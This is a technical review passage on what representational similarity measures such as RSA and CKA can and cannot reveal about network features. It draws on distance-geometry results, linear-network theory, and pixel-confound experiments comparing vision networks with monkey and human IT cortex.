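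The correlations in the table probably overstate how well the measures track finer differences between networks. The collection included untrained versions of several architectures, which differ from the trained networks in both behaviour and representation. This contrast alone can produce a substantial correlation, even if a measure does not track differences among the trained networks. Bo and colleagues note that they focused on coarse distinctions. They also measured behaviour using a linear classifier on the networks' activations, and a different readout might favour other measures.

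The relationship appears much weaker among closely matched networks. Cui and colleagues took 50 ResNets that differed only in their random initial weights, picked the one most accurate on corrupted images, and tested whether networks less similar to it also differed more from it in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.139 for plain CKA and 0.145 after correcting for input similarity. The networks' accuracies on ordinary images were mostly within a fraction of a percentage point of each other, so there was little difference to predict there, but the score would not help much in choosing among such networks.

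Researchers can compare a language model's representations with its own behaviour. Schiekiera and colleagues gave each of their eight models a noun and 16 candidate words, and asked it to choose the two most closely related in meaning. Each noun had 313 trials, in which every other noun in the vocabulary appeared once as a candidate. Two nouns counted as similar in behaviour if the model made similar choices for both. These behavioural similarities correlated at 0.43 with the similarities between the model's internal representations. When the models freely named five associations instead, the correlation was only 0.18, probably because the answers were spread over so many words that two nouns seldom shared any.

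Both figures are well below the 0.74 achieved by the internal representations of the seven other models, so in these tests a model's internal geometry was easier to predict from those representations than from its own word choices. In a regression on words held out from fitting, general word statistics and the other models together explained 56.9% of the variance in a model's internal similarities, and adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7%. The small increase reflects information in the choices about the individual model beyond what it has in common with the others. The study is correlational, and it proposes changing specific activations to see whether the word choices shift as predicted.

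## Mathematical results on what the distances determine

The survey of vision networks could not show whether low scores between families came from different features or from the same features at different strengths. Scoring more networks would not have settled this, because distances determine the shape of a cloud of points, and many different sets of features produce the same shape even when the activations are known exactly.

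### From distances back to points

A table of exact Euclidean distances between points determines nearly everything about how the points are arranged. Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015), in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, illustrate this with the train times between five Swiss cities. They treat the times as distances and reconstruct a map that, after rotation and scaling, fits the real one well. The map has to be rotated because distances don't determine which way is north.

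The reconstruction takes two steps. Let D be the n × n table of squared distances. The first step, double centring, subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adds back the overall mean, and multiplies the result by −½. In matrix form,

B = −½ J D J, with J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. B is the table of inner products between the stimuli, measured from the centre of the cloud. To see why, expand the squared distance:

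d²(i, j) = xᵢ·xᵢ − 2 xᵢ·xⱼ + xⱼ·xⱼ.

Subtracting the row and column means removes the outer terms, because each depends on only one stimulus. Multiplying by −½ then turns the middle term into xᵢ·xⱼ.

The second step is an eigendecomposition, B = UΛUᵀ, which finds perpendicular axes (the columns of U) and the amount of variation along each (the eigenvalues in Λ). The rows of UΛ^½ are coordinates for the stimuli that reproduce the original distances exactly. This works whenever B has no negative eigenvalues, a condition that *Universal optimality of the double-centred matrix under unitarily invariant norms* (2026) credits to Young, Householder and Schoenberg. Torgerson and Gower turned this result into a practical method, now called classical multidimensional scaling.

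In the four-stimulus example, network A has squared distances of 1, 4 and 5, and the eigenvalues of the matrix B are 4, 1, 0 and 0. The reconstructed points are (±1, ±½), the corners of a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. Network B has the same distances, so it gives the same rectangle.

The distances do not determine the position of the cloud of points, its rotation or whether it is a mirror image. The missing rotation matters most here, because a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) makes the same point about neurons: each neuron's responses to the stimuli determine the geometry, but sets of neurons with different responses can produce the same geometry.

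The axes of the reconstruction do not always correspond to the network's features. In network A they do, with colour along the long side of the rectangle and shape along the short side, because colour and shape are uncorrelated across these stimuli and have different weights. If the weights were equal, the four points would form a square, and any pair of perpendicular axes would be as good as any other. Axes along the sides would be colour and shape, while axes along the diagonals would be two other features, one that separates the red circle from the blue square and one that separates the red square from the blue circle. A network with those two features has exactly the same distances as one that encodes colour and shape, so the distances give no reason to prefer colour and shape, though most people would find that description more natural.

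The Pearson score is 1 exactly when one list of squared distances is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so the distances need not be equal. Suppose the second network also has a separate direction for each stimulus, active only for that stimulus and equally strong for all of them. This adds the same amount to every squared distance, so the score stays at 1 even though only the second network has memorised the individual stimuli.

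### Squared distances as a sum over features

Suppose a network encodes several features, each along its own direction. Write f(i) for the value of feature f on stimulus i, w_f for the feature's weight, and u_f for its direction, a vector of length 1. Leaving aside a constant, the representation of stimulus i is Σ_f w_f f(i) u_f. The difference between two stimuli is then Σ_f w_f (f(i) − f(j)) u_f. Squaring its length gives one term for each feature and one cross term for each pair of features, and the cross terms contain the inner products of the directions. If the directions are perpendicular, the cross terms are zero and

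d²(i, j) = Σ_f w_f² (f(i) − f(j))².

An RDM of squared distances is therefore a weighted sum of simpler tables, one per feature, and the individual tables are hard to recover from the sum alone. In the square example, the colour and shape tables add up to the same total as the tables for the two diagonal features. If two features vary together across the stimuli, their tables are identical.

The second possibility alone can give a perfect score to two networks with no feature in common. For example, one network might encode only colour and the other only shape, both with weight 1. The first stimulus set contains two red circles and two blue squares, and the two stimuli of each kind differ in something neither network encodes, such as position. The second set contains the four combinations of these colours and shapes, including a red square and a blue circle.

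| Stimuli | Pairs | Colour-only network | Shape-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two red circles, two blue squares | 2 pairs of the same kind | 0 | 0 |
| | 4 pairs of different kinds | 1 | 1 |
| Four crossed stimuli | 2 pairs that differ only in shape | 0 | 1 |
| | 2 pairs that differ only in colour | 1 | 0 |
| | 2 pairs that differ in both | 1 | 1 |

On the confounded set the two columns agree everywhere, so the score is 1. On the crossed set both columns have a mean of 2/3. The products of the deviations are −2/9 for each of the four pairs that differ in one feature and 1/9 for each of the two that differ in both, so they add up to −2/3. The squared deviations add up to 4/3 in each column, so the score is −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5. The same two networks therefore get different scores when only the stimuli change. Researchers have since produced the same ambiguity in trained networks.

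The score is negative only because the set is small. With m images of each of the four kinds, it is −1/(4m − 2), which is −0.5 for one image of each and about −0.03 for ten. The score on the confounded set stays perfect as more images are added. For a large set with equal numbers of each colour and each shape, the score between the two networks equals the square of the correlation between colour and shape in the stimuli. If 90% of the red objects are circles and 90% of the blue ones are squares, the correlation is 0.8 and the score is 0.64. Natural photographs contain many such correlations (grass is green and usually lies below the animal), so two networks can get a moderately high score on photographs without sharing any feature.

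### Looking at the pairs that drive the score

The numerator of the Pearson formula is a sum over pairs of stimuli, so a researcher can calculate how much each pair contributes to the score and look at the pictures in it. On the confounded set, each of the two same-kind pairs contributes 1/3 to the score of 1, and each of the four mixed pairs contributes 1/12.

The decomposition correctly identifies which stimuli produce the agreement, but not which features. It shows that both networks treat the two red circles as alike and the two blue squares as alike. Both could do so because of colour, both because of shape, or one because of colour and the other because of shape. All these cases produce the same two tables, so any calculation that uses only the tables gives the same result for all of them, whether it is the list of contributions, clustering, plotting or a more elaborate statistic. The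 list is still useful for choosing the next stimuli. A researcher who finds that red circles and blue squares produce most of the agreement knows to add blue circles and red squares.

The numerator of linear CKA, as Kornblith and colleagues define it, can also be written as a sum over pairs of units, with one unit from each network. When we compare network A with itself, the numerator is 17, of which 16 comes from the colour unit and 1 from the shape unit. When we compare A with its rotated copy B, the total is again 17, but it comes from six pairs of units, and every unit of B responds to both colour and shape. We can still attribute 16 of the 17 to A's first unit, but we can call that part "colour" only because we built the unit ourselves. In a trained network, someone would first have to establish what each unit or direction encodes, which is the problem we started with.

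### Assumptions that could identify the features

We can identify features by adding information that the distances lack. The simplest way is to use stimuli in which the candidate features vary independently. The distance tables for colour and shape then differ, and regressing the observed squared distances on them gives each feature's squared weight. This works for the features the researcher thought to vary, but it doesn't rule out an unnamed feature that varies along with colour. It also doesn't distinguish a network with colour and shape features from one with the two diagonal features when both networks produce the same distances.

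Another possible assumption is that features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most stimuli. Rotating sparse features usually mixes them into directions that are active most of the time, so the sparsest axes may be the right ones. But this assumption can give the wrong answer. In the square with equal weights, measured from its centre, every stimulus has two non-zero coordinates along the colour and shape axes but only one along the diagonals. A search for sparse axes would therefore pick the diagonals even if the network had one unit for colour and one for shape. Sparse dictionaries learned from activations depend on the same assumption.

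If an intervention removes one direction from a network's activations, and the network then confuses red with blue but still distinguishes circles from squares, that direction carries colour information the network uses. A table of distances does not contain this information, because a direction can contribute a lot to the distances without affecting the output.

### What the geometry does settle

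The distances determine what a linear readout can extract from a layer, even though they do not identify the layer's features. A linear readout computes a weighted sum of the activations, which is also the first step each unit in the next layer performs. Rotating the activations does not change what the readout can extract, because its weights can be rotated to match. Kriegeskorte and Wei argue that the geometry defined by the distances captures all the information available to both linear and nonlinear decoders. In their setting, it also determines how well an ideal observer could distinguish stimuli using noisy neural responses.

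*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA is a normalised average of the agreement between linear readouts from two networks. A decoding target z assigns one number to each stimulus, for example 1 for red and −1 for blue. The best readout from each network maximises the inner product with z minus a penalty on the squared weights. If X and Y are the two networks' centred activation matrices, with one row per stimulus, the best readouts are XXᵀz and YYᵀz, up to a constant. Their inner product, zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz, measures how well the networks agree on that target. Averaged over random targets whose values for different stimuli are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this agreement equals, up to a constant, the sum of the products of corresponding entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ. That sum is the numerator of linear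 CKA, and normalising it gives CKA itself.

The derivation explains why networks A and C, which encode the same features with exchanged weights, had a CKA of only 0.47. Colour and shape can both be decoded perfectly from either network. But under the same penalty on weights, A's colour readout is four times as strong as C's, and its shape readout is a quarter as strong. The score is (4·1 + 1·4)/(4² + 1²) = 8/17. If the penalty applies to the variance of the readout's output instead of its weights, the same derivation leads to canonical correlation analysis, which gives A and C a score of 1. Choosing between the two measures therefore means deciding whether a difference in how easily a feature can be read out should count.

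CKA is 1 for the colour-only and shape-only networks on the four confounded stimuli. This is correct as a statement about decoding, because any target that can be decoded from one network on those stimuli can also be decoded from the other. It is no longer correct if a blue circle is added, because colour and shape are then no longer perfectly confounded.

The average covers every possible labelling of the stimuli, and most labellings correspond to no task that anyone cares about. Two networks could agree on average and still differ completely on one important target. Harvey and colleagues also show how to calculate agreement on the most and least favourable targets, which would reveal some of these differences.

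Harvey and colleagues find a looser connection for Procrustes distance, the mismatch P that remains after the best rotation. If each network's table of inner products is scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, and R is the participation ratio of the difference between the two tables, then the average squared difference between the networks' readouts lies between P⁴/R and (4P² − P⁴)/R. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees similar readouts, but similar readouts guarantee a small Procrustes distance only when R is small. If the difference between the tables is spread over 100 directions, the average squared difference in readouts cannot exceed 0.04, even at the largest possible Procrustes distance. They do not derive such a result for the Pearson score on distances. That score uses the same information as CKA but with a different baseline, so the link to decoding probably holds roughly,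 without the exact guarantee.

One can also define similarity by information instead of geometry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as similar when neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. This definition ignores feature weights, so A and C are equivalent, which seems right. But it does not remove the confounding. The colour-only and shape-only networks are also equivalent on the confounded stimuli, because each representation reveals only the kind of stimulus.

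### One function, many geometries

A researcher could infer from a low similarity score that two networks compute different things if a network's task determined its representational geometry. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows when this inference is valid for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, which are simple enough to analyse completely. The input weights W₁ turn an input x into a hidden representation h = W₁x, and the readout weights W₂ turn h into the output W₂W₁x. Because the output depends only on the product W₂W₁, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves it unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. This replacement generally changes the distances between hidden representations, unless Q is a rotation or reflection.

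Braun and colleagues describe every set of weights that achieves the lowest possible training error and distinguish four types of solution, some of which include others.

| Solution type | What it minimises besides the error | Hidden similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | the size of the whole map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | hidden activations and readout weights, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique |
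| Minimum weight-norm | all weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique |

The similarity matrix holds the inner products between the hidden representations of every pair of training inputs. Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine this matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on the particular choice of weights.

A task with 16 items shows how much freedom the task-agnostic types of solution have. The network has to place each item in a hierarchy of categories (a pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable). Some weights solve the task as well as any others but produce hidden activations that depict an elephant when drawn as an image with one row per unit and one column per item. The similarity matrix of this network has plenty of structure, but none of it comes from the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, by contrast,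 items that are close in the hierarchy have similar representations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the matrix reflects a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs.

Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among solutions of one type and tracked the RSA scores between them. Scores that involved a task-agnostic network fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function, while scores between task-specific networks stayed constant. A minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function, because each type has its own unique matrix.

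Trained networks do often have geometries that reflect their tasks, and Braun and colleagues ask what could produce this. Good performance on new data does not, since it too depends only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not either, for the same reason. Robustness to noise in the weights does. A network with a single hidden unit is enough to see the difference. Suppose that the output should equal the input, so that w₂w₁ = 1. One solution has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, and another has both equal to 1. An error ε in the input reaches the output as w₂w₁ε = ε in both networks. But if the weights themselves have errors ε₁ and ε₂, the output for an input of 1 is

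(w₂ + ε₂)(w₁ + ε₁) ≈ 1 + w₂ε₁ + w₁ε₂,

and in the unbalanced network the error in the readout weight grows tenfold. The expected damage depends on w₁² + w₂², which is smallest when the two weights are equal.

The general result has the same form. With suitably scaled noise in both sets of weights, the expected error grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the quantity that defines the minimum representation-norm solution. Only solutions of this type are optimally robust, and their geometry is unique. In these solutions, the strength of each direction in the hidden layer depends on how strongly the outputs vary with it. Networks like A and C could solve the same task with different readouts, but at most one of them could be optimally robust. A researcher who knew the solution type could infer something about the function from the score, but would not know which directions are features, because the hidden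 representation is still unique only up to a rotation or reflection.

For nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues have experiments but no complete theory. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Its 1,024 hidden units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative. They then changed the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. This condition is weaker than in the linear case, because the outputs could change as long as the same one stayed highest. They also made changes that preserve the network's output exactly on the data, such as adding hidden units that don't affect it. These changes could also make the similarity matrix task-agnostic. Networks with rescaled units or useless extra units lost accuracy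 faster under weight noise than the original did, as the linear theory predicts. Duplicating units did less harm, because the noise in the two copies partly averages out.

These results describe which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. Gradient descent from small initial weights tends towards solutions with small weights, and Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different random weights share the directions in which their representations vary most. Ordinary trained networks are therefore unlikely to contain the contrived representations that the theory allows. Even so, a low similarity score does not in general imply that two networks compute different functions, unless there is some reason to think that both are of a task-specific type.

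### Symmetries in the stimuli

The transformations in Braun's analysis can be drastic. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) find that a much narrower kind of change can also alter the distances. In their simplest example, the stimuli are angles on a circle and four units have preferred angles 90° apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the difference between the stimulus and its preferred angle, or zero if the cosine is negative. The only free parameter is the offset φ, which rotates all four preferred angles together. If every angle is equally common, all offsets are equally good.

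With four test stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and an offset of zero, each stimulus activates exactly one unit, and the squared distance between any two stimuli is 2. With an offset of 45°, each stimulus activates two units, and the squared distance is 1 between neighbouring stimuli and still 2 between opposite ones. Linear CKA between the two networks is 0.82, although they differ only in where the first unit sits on the circle. For these stimuli, the Pearson score is undefined when one offset is zero, because the distances don't vary. It is exactly 1 between any two offsets strictly between 0° and 90°, because the distances then take only two values in the same pattern. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth warn that the choice of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect.

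The proof extends to any symmetry of the stimuli, such as rotation. If the symmetry leaves the distribution of stimuli unchanged and the task respects it, then applying it to a network's inputs doesn't change the network's best achievable performance. This fails for tasks that break the symmetry, for example if upright images matter more than tilted ones. For the similarity matrix to stay the same for all stimuli as well, applying the symmetry must only rotate or reflect the activations. Networks designed to respect the symmetry can meet this condition, but most others don't.

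The effect shrinks as more units cover the circle. For a fixed tuning width and a number of units n divisible by 4, the cosine similarity between two stimuli varies with the offset by at most (2/n) tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for 4 units and 0.025 for 16. The variation grows again if each unit responds to a narrower range of angles, so a large network does not guarantee a small effect. In some simulations, training noise or a penalty on activity also reduced 15 units to effectively four.

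The clearest evidence from images comes from small networks trained to reproduce rotated versions of a single handwritten Japanese character. Across many training runs, CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew (a correlation of −0.91), while a network's reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with its offset (0.03). Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that the similarity matrices of three standard pretrained vision models change with the starting angle of a rotated image. They present this only as proof that the effect can occur in such models, and do not claim that the different matrices in these models are functionally equivalent. It is unknown how often symmetries lower the scores between large networks.

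### More features than units

The formula that adds up the features assumes that their directions are perpendicular, but a layer with m units has room for only m perpendicular directions. Many researchers believe that networks encode more features than they have units, which is called superposition. The features' directions must then overlap. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) work out how this overlap affects similarity scores.

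They write the activations as y = Az, where z lists the values of n features and A is a matrix with m rows, m being smaller than n. The squared distance between two stimuli becomes

d²(i, j) = (zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ G (zᵢ − zⱼ), with G = AᵀA.

The diagonal of G holds the squared weights of the features, and the other entries hold the overlaps between their directions, which produce the cross terms that vanished before. Liu and colleagues analyse RSA with inner products in place of distances. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, then for many stimuli both the RSA score and linear CKA approach the same value,

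Σ (G_a)ᵢⱼ(G_b)ᵢⱼ / √( Σ (G_a)ᵢⱼ² · Σ (G_b)ᵢⱼ² ),

where G_a and G_b belong to the two networks. Two networks with identical features therefore score below 1 whenever they weight or overlap those features differently.

How far below depends on the directions that represent the features in each network. If the entries of A are drawn at random from a normal distribution, independently for each network, the expected score is about m/(m + n + 1). With 1,000 features and 100 units this is 0.09, although the two networks encode exactly the same features. If only a few features are active at a time, compressed sensing theory guarantees that a suitable method can still recover all of them from the activations, provided that m is at least on the order of k ln(n/k), where k is the number of active features. This is about 39 when 8 out of 1,000 features are active. The exact constant is unknown, but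 100 units would plausibly be enough.

Because of compression, a pair of networks that shares more features can score lower than a pair that shares fewer. For example, by the same approximation, a network with 300 units and 1,000 features has an expected score of 0.14 with a 100-unit network that has all the same features, and 0.16 with a 300-unit network that shares only 700 of them. Liu and colleagues found this kind of reversal in simulations with overlaps between 70% and 100%.

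The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumption that the two networks' directions are unrelated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that networks with similar architectures and training may have related directions, in which case the scores would fall less. This seems to matter in trained networks. In Parra's experiment, language models trained on the same text with different seeds had CKA values of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, far above what independent random directions would produce under heavy compression. The formula also ignores the fact that real features occur together. The figure of 0.09 is best read as showing how low a score can go when two networks share every feature, not as an estimate for any actual pair of models.

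## Experiments in which networks with different features match

The colour-only and shape-only networks scored 1 on four confounded stimuli despite having different features, but they were toy networks and the stimuli were hand-picked. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested whether such matches also occur with full-sized networks, thousands of photographs and many categories. They planted a feature in ordinary images and trained networks that relied on it. They revised the preprint in 2023 and presented a workshop version in 2024.

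They were mainly concerned with comparisons between vision networks and brains. Networks trained to classify photographs get high similarity scores when compared with recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. Many researchers have inferred from these scores that the networks and the cortex process images in similar ways. Yet in psychological experiments people recognise objects mainly by shape, while many of these networks rely on texture. Both findings could be true if a high score does not require shared features.

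### Two known transformations

The first of the four studies uses points in a plane and two systems whose workings are known exactly. Each system is defined by a kernel, a formula that gives the inner product between the representations of two stimuli x and y without computing the representations themselves:

- Radial-basis kernel: κ₁(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)
- Cosine kernel: κ₂(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

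The radial-basis kernel depends only on the distance between the two points, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The cosine kernel depends only on the angle between the points as seen from the origin. The underlying representations are very different, because the cosine kernel puts every point on a circle of radius 1 and the radial-basis kernel puts the points in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Dujmović and colleagues correlate the tables of inner products. Squared distances would give the same Pearson score, because the squared distance between two representations is 2 − 2κ under both kernels.

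Each data set has 100 points in two clusters. In the first, the clusters are centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 apart and their cosine is 0.25, so points from different clusters are far apart and at a wide angle, and the two tables correlate strongly. In the second, the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8). They are also 9.9 apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine is 1. Within the cluster near the origin, points can be close together and still differ widely in direction. For example, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are only 2.1 apart, but their cosine is 0.47. The correlation is now low, although neither system has changed.

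Dujmović and colleagues name two effects. In the mimic effect, systems that transform their inputs differently have similar geometries because of how the stimuli are structured. In the modulation effect, the similarity score between two fixed systems depends on which stimuli are used.

This study demonstrates both effects, but it is weak evidence about features because systems with different formulas don't necessarily encode different things. On the first data set, both systems mainly separate the two clusters, so one could reasonably say that cluster membership is a feature they share.

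### One pixel that reveals the category

The second study uses VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Dujmović and colleagues started with a copy of the network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They then recorded the last convolutional layer's responses to 100 test images from each class, computed correlation distances, and took the median distance between each pair of classes. The resulting 45 distances served as the target.

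Next they looked for ten positions in the image, one for each class, whose distances from each other followed the target. If the normal network represented dogs as close to cats and far from ships, the dog position had to be near the cat position and far from the ship position. A program tried random positions and kept any set whose distances had a Spearman correlation above 0.70 with the target. It then shifted the positions slightly until the correlation exceeded 0.90. Such a close fit is possible partly because ten positions have 20 coordinates, which leaves 16 degrees of freedom after discounting shifts, rotation and scale, since these don't affect the order of the distances.

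The researchers added one pixel to every image at the position assigned to its class and trained more copies of VGG-16 on the modified images. The distances between positions were uncorrelated with the target in one control condition and negatively correlated with it in the other. Each condition used ten sets of positions.

The trick works only if the network's representations preserve the distances between pixels. This is plausible in a convolutional network because its filters are local. Neighbouring pixels activate overlapping sets of units in the last convolutional layer, while distant pixels activate different ones.

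The researchers tested each network's accuracy on images with and without the pixel to establish which feature it used. The table gives these results along with each network's RSA score against the normal network. The paper plots the RSA scores as bars but doesn't state their values in the text, so the table describes them relative to the ceiling, the agreement expected between normally trained networks.

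| Pixel positions in training | Accuracy without pixel | Accuracy with pixel | Score without pixel | Score with pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pixel (normal network) | high | unchanged | – | – |
| Follow the target distances | near chance | perfect | low | near the ceiling |
| Uncorrelated with them | near chance | perfect | low | much lower |
| Negatively correlated with them | near chance | perfect | low | much lower |

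The network in the second row could not classify images without the pixel, while the normal network did not use it. Yet on images that contained both the object and the pixel, their representations matched about as well as those of two normally trained networks would.

The lower scores in the two control conditions suggest that the two networks had learned different features by the last convolutional layer, rather than differing only in the classifier on top. If only the classifiers had differed, the control networks should have scored just as high, since they differed only in where the pixels were.

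In the uncorrelated condition, the pixel also predicted the class perfectly, but the score was much lower. Predicting the class is therefore not enough for a planted feature to produce a match. Dujmović and colleagues call a feature that does produce one a second-order confound, meaning that its distances between categories, as well as its values, follow those of the other feature. Two categories have only one distance between them, so this adds no further requirement, which is why the colour-only and shape-only networks matched so easily. With ten categories, 45 distances have to correspond, which is unlikely to happen by chance, but in this experiment the search program produced that correspondence.

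Dujmović and colleagues computed the scores on 50 images, using the five from each class whose activations were closest to the class average, because CIFAR-10 images of the same class vary a great deal. This selection gives more weight to distances between classes, which the pixels imitate, so it probably raised the score. The pixel networks also started from ImageNet weights and might have kept some ordinary visual features, but their low scores on images without the pixel suggest that these features contributed little.

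### Matching a monkey's visual cortex

In the third study, Dujmović and colleagues replaced the normal network with recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques. The stimuli were 3,200 images of eight kinds of object, including faces, fruits, cars and chairs. They computed the 28 distances between categories in the recordings, then chose positions for a white patch so that the distances between positions followed those in the recordings. The patch was 5 × 5 pixels because the networks struggled to learn from a single pixel with so few images. This time the networks started from random weights, so features left over from ImageNet could not explain a match.

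The networks again relied entirely on the white patch. When its positions followed the monkeys' distances, they scored as high against the recordings as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unmodified images. Researchers had cited scores like that of the ImageNet network as evidence that such networks resemble visual cortex. The patch-reliant networks scored significantly lower when the positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the monkeys' distances, and they scored low in all three conditions when the images had no patch.

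This comparison is less clean than the one between two networks because the monkeys had seen only the original images, so their cortex and the patch network were responding to different stimuli. The result would hold for a shared set of images only if the monkeys' cortex ignored the patch, as the normal network did. That assumption seems reasonable for a small white square, but the experiment does not test it.

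### Ordinary category hierarchies

In the second and third studies, the researchers chose the positions to produce a match. These studies therefore show that systems using different features can match, but provide very little evidence of how often this happens. Dujmović and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that texture and shape may both predict an object's category even if the distances between textures don't correspond to the distances between shapes.

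They answer that real categories form hierarchies. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles a ship, probably in shape, colour and texture alike. Two features may therefore produce the same broad divisions even if they differ in everything else. The following invented distances show how much the broad divisions can contribute to a match.

| Pair | Distance by texture | Distance by shape |
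|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 2 | 1 |
| plane, ship | 1 | 3 |
| dog, plane | 6 | 5 |
| dog, ship | 5 | 6 |
| cat, plane | 5 | 6 |
| cat, ship | 6 | 5 |

Dogs and cats are further apart than planes and ships by texture, but closer together by shape. The four animal-vehicle pairs are also in opposite orders in the two columns. The Pearson score is 0.79, even though the only similarity between the columns is that animals are far from vehicles.

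In the fourth study, Dujmović and colleagues tested this idea against recordings from human IT cortex. The images fell into six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. The researchers placed the revealing pixels by hand, without consulting the brain distances. Pixels for animate categories were closer to each other than to those for inanimate ones, and pixels for faces were closer together than those for bodies. They made five such arrangements and, for comparison, others with random positions. They trained the networks on 818 images and computed the scores on 92 others.

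The pixel networks' RSA scores with human IT cortex were as high as those of a network trained on the unmodified images when the pixel positions were hierarchical, but significantly lower when the positions were random.

### How likely such matches are in practice

The fourth study makes accidental matches more plausible, because a feature only has to reproduce a few broad divisions rather than a long list of distances, and many natural features probably do. However, the pixel positions were not entirely independent of the target. Earlier work on the same images had found that distances in IT cortex separate animate from inanimate things, and the researchers arranged the pixels by that division. The random condition also shows that a feature that merely reveals the category will not usually match as well.

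A natural feature alone can therefore produce a score as high as a normal network's if the distances for that feature follow the category hierarchy. None of the four studies measures whether texture or colour meets this condition in the image sets that researchers use. Dujmović and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how likely such confounds are. They describe mistaken inferences from high scores as "not just possible but also probable", but later concede that their findings cannot establish whether such confounds exist in current data sets. The concession fits the evidence best, although the workshop version, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), argues that the confounds "likely exist".

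The high score in the fourth study does reflect a real similarity, because the pixel network and human IT cortex both separate animate things from inanimate ones. But it does not show that they use the same visual properties to do so. When the images have a strong category structure, a high score is better evidence of shared categories than of shared visual features.

*Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (Grujičić, 2024) describes a possible real case. One group of researchers found that certain types of vision network rely on texture, and another found that networks of the same types all matched human IT cortex about equally well. We would expect this if texture mimicked shape in the test images. But a network that classifies by texture may still encode shape, so some of the match could be genuine. Dujmović and colleagues also cite Xu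 and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), who found that the match between networks and the brain depends on the images used. The modulation effect would explain this, but so would a difference in how strongly networks and brains encode the same features.

### What a change of stimuli exposes

In the second and third studies, the high scores disappeared when the researchers removed the pixel or patch. RSA failed to reveal the difference between the networks on one set of images but revealed it on the other, so the experiments are as much an argument for using several stimulus sets as against RSA. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) say in an earlier version of the preprint, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, that two systems with similar representations should score high whatever the stimuli. They want high scores on very different data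 sets before anyone draws strong conclusions.

This is harder to do with natural photographs. The researchers knew which pixel to remove because they had put it there, but a photograph has a great many properties that might be responsible for a match. Standard ways of controlling for confounds, such as balancing the stimuli, work only if the researcher knows what the confound is. A drop in the score on new stimuli doesn't identify the feature or prove that the networks' features differ. In the pixel experiments, the accuracy tests established that the features differed.

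Dujmović and colleagues also recommend combining RSA with other methods, including CKA and canonical correlation analysis. This is unlikely to solve the problem if every method uses the same stimuli, since the colour-only and shape-only networks also matched perfectly on CKA. Their advice to run controlled experiments that manipulate the suspected feature is more useful, because it produces new data instead of another statistic computed from the same data.

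The earlier version of the preprint proposes using RSA to reject models but not to select them, since any correct model of a brain must reproduce its similarity structure. The warning about selection is sound, but a low score is evidence only that a model doesn't reproduce the brain's geometry. As with networks A and C, it doesn't show that the model has the wrong features.

### Whether the geometry is the representation

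Some defenders of RSA would reject the pixel experiments as irrelevant because they think a system's geometry is its representation of the world. Dujmović and colleagues relate this to a long-standing dispute in the philosophy of mind. Externalists hold that what an internal state represents depends on its relation to things in the world, so a state that tracks a pixel and one that tracks the shape of a dog represent different things. According to holists, internal states get their meaning from their relations to each other, so two systems with the same distances between states have the same representations by definition.

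Dujmović and colleagues accepted in the earlier version of their preprint that their results were "not problematic" for holists. In the revised version, they argue that holists should be concerned, because the similarity of two geometries changes with the stimuli.

Holists can reasonably reply that a representation is the geometry over all the stimuli a system might encounter, and that an experiment only samples it. The pixel network and the normal network then have different representations, and the high score was a sampling error. On this view, holists and externalists draw the same conclusion from the pixel experiments. They still disagree about systems whose distances match on every relevant stimulus, such as the network with equally weighted colour and shape and the one with the two diagonal features. Holists would say that these two networks represent the same thing, externalists would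 say that they don't, and no RSA score could settle this disagreement.

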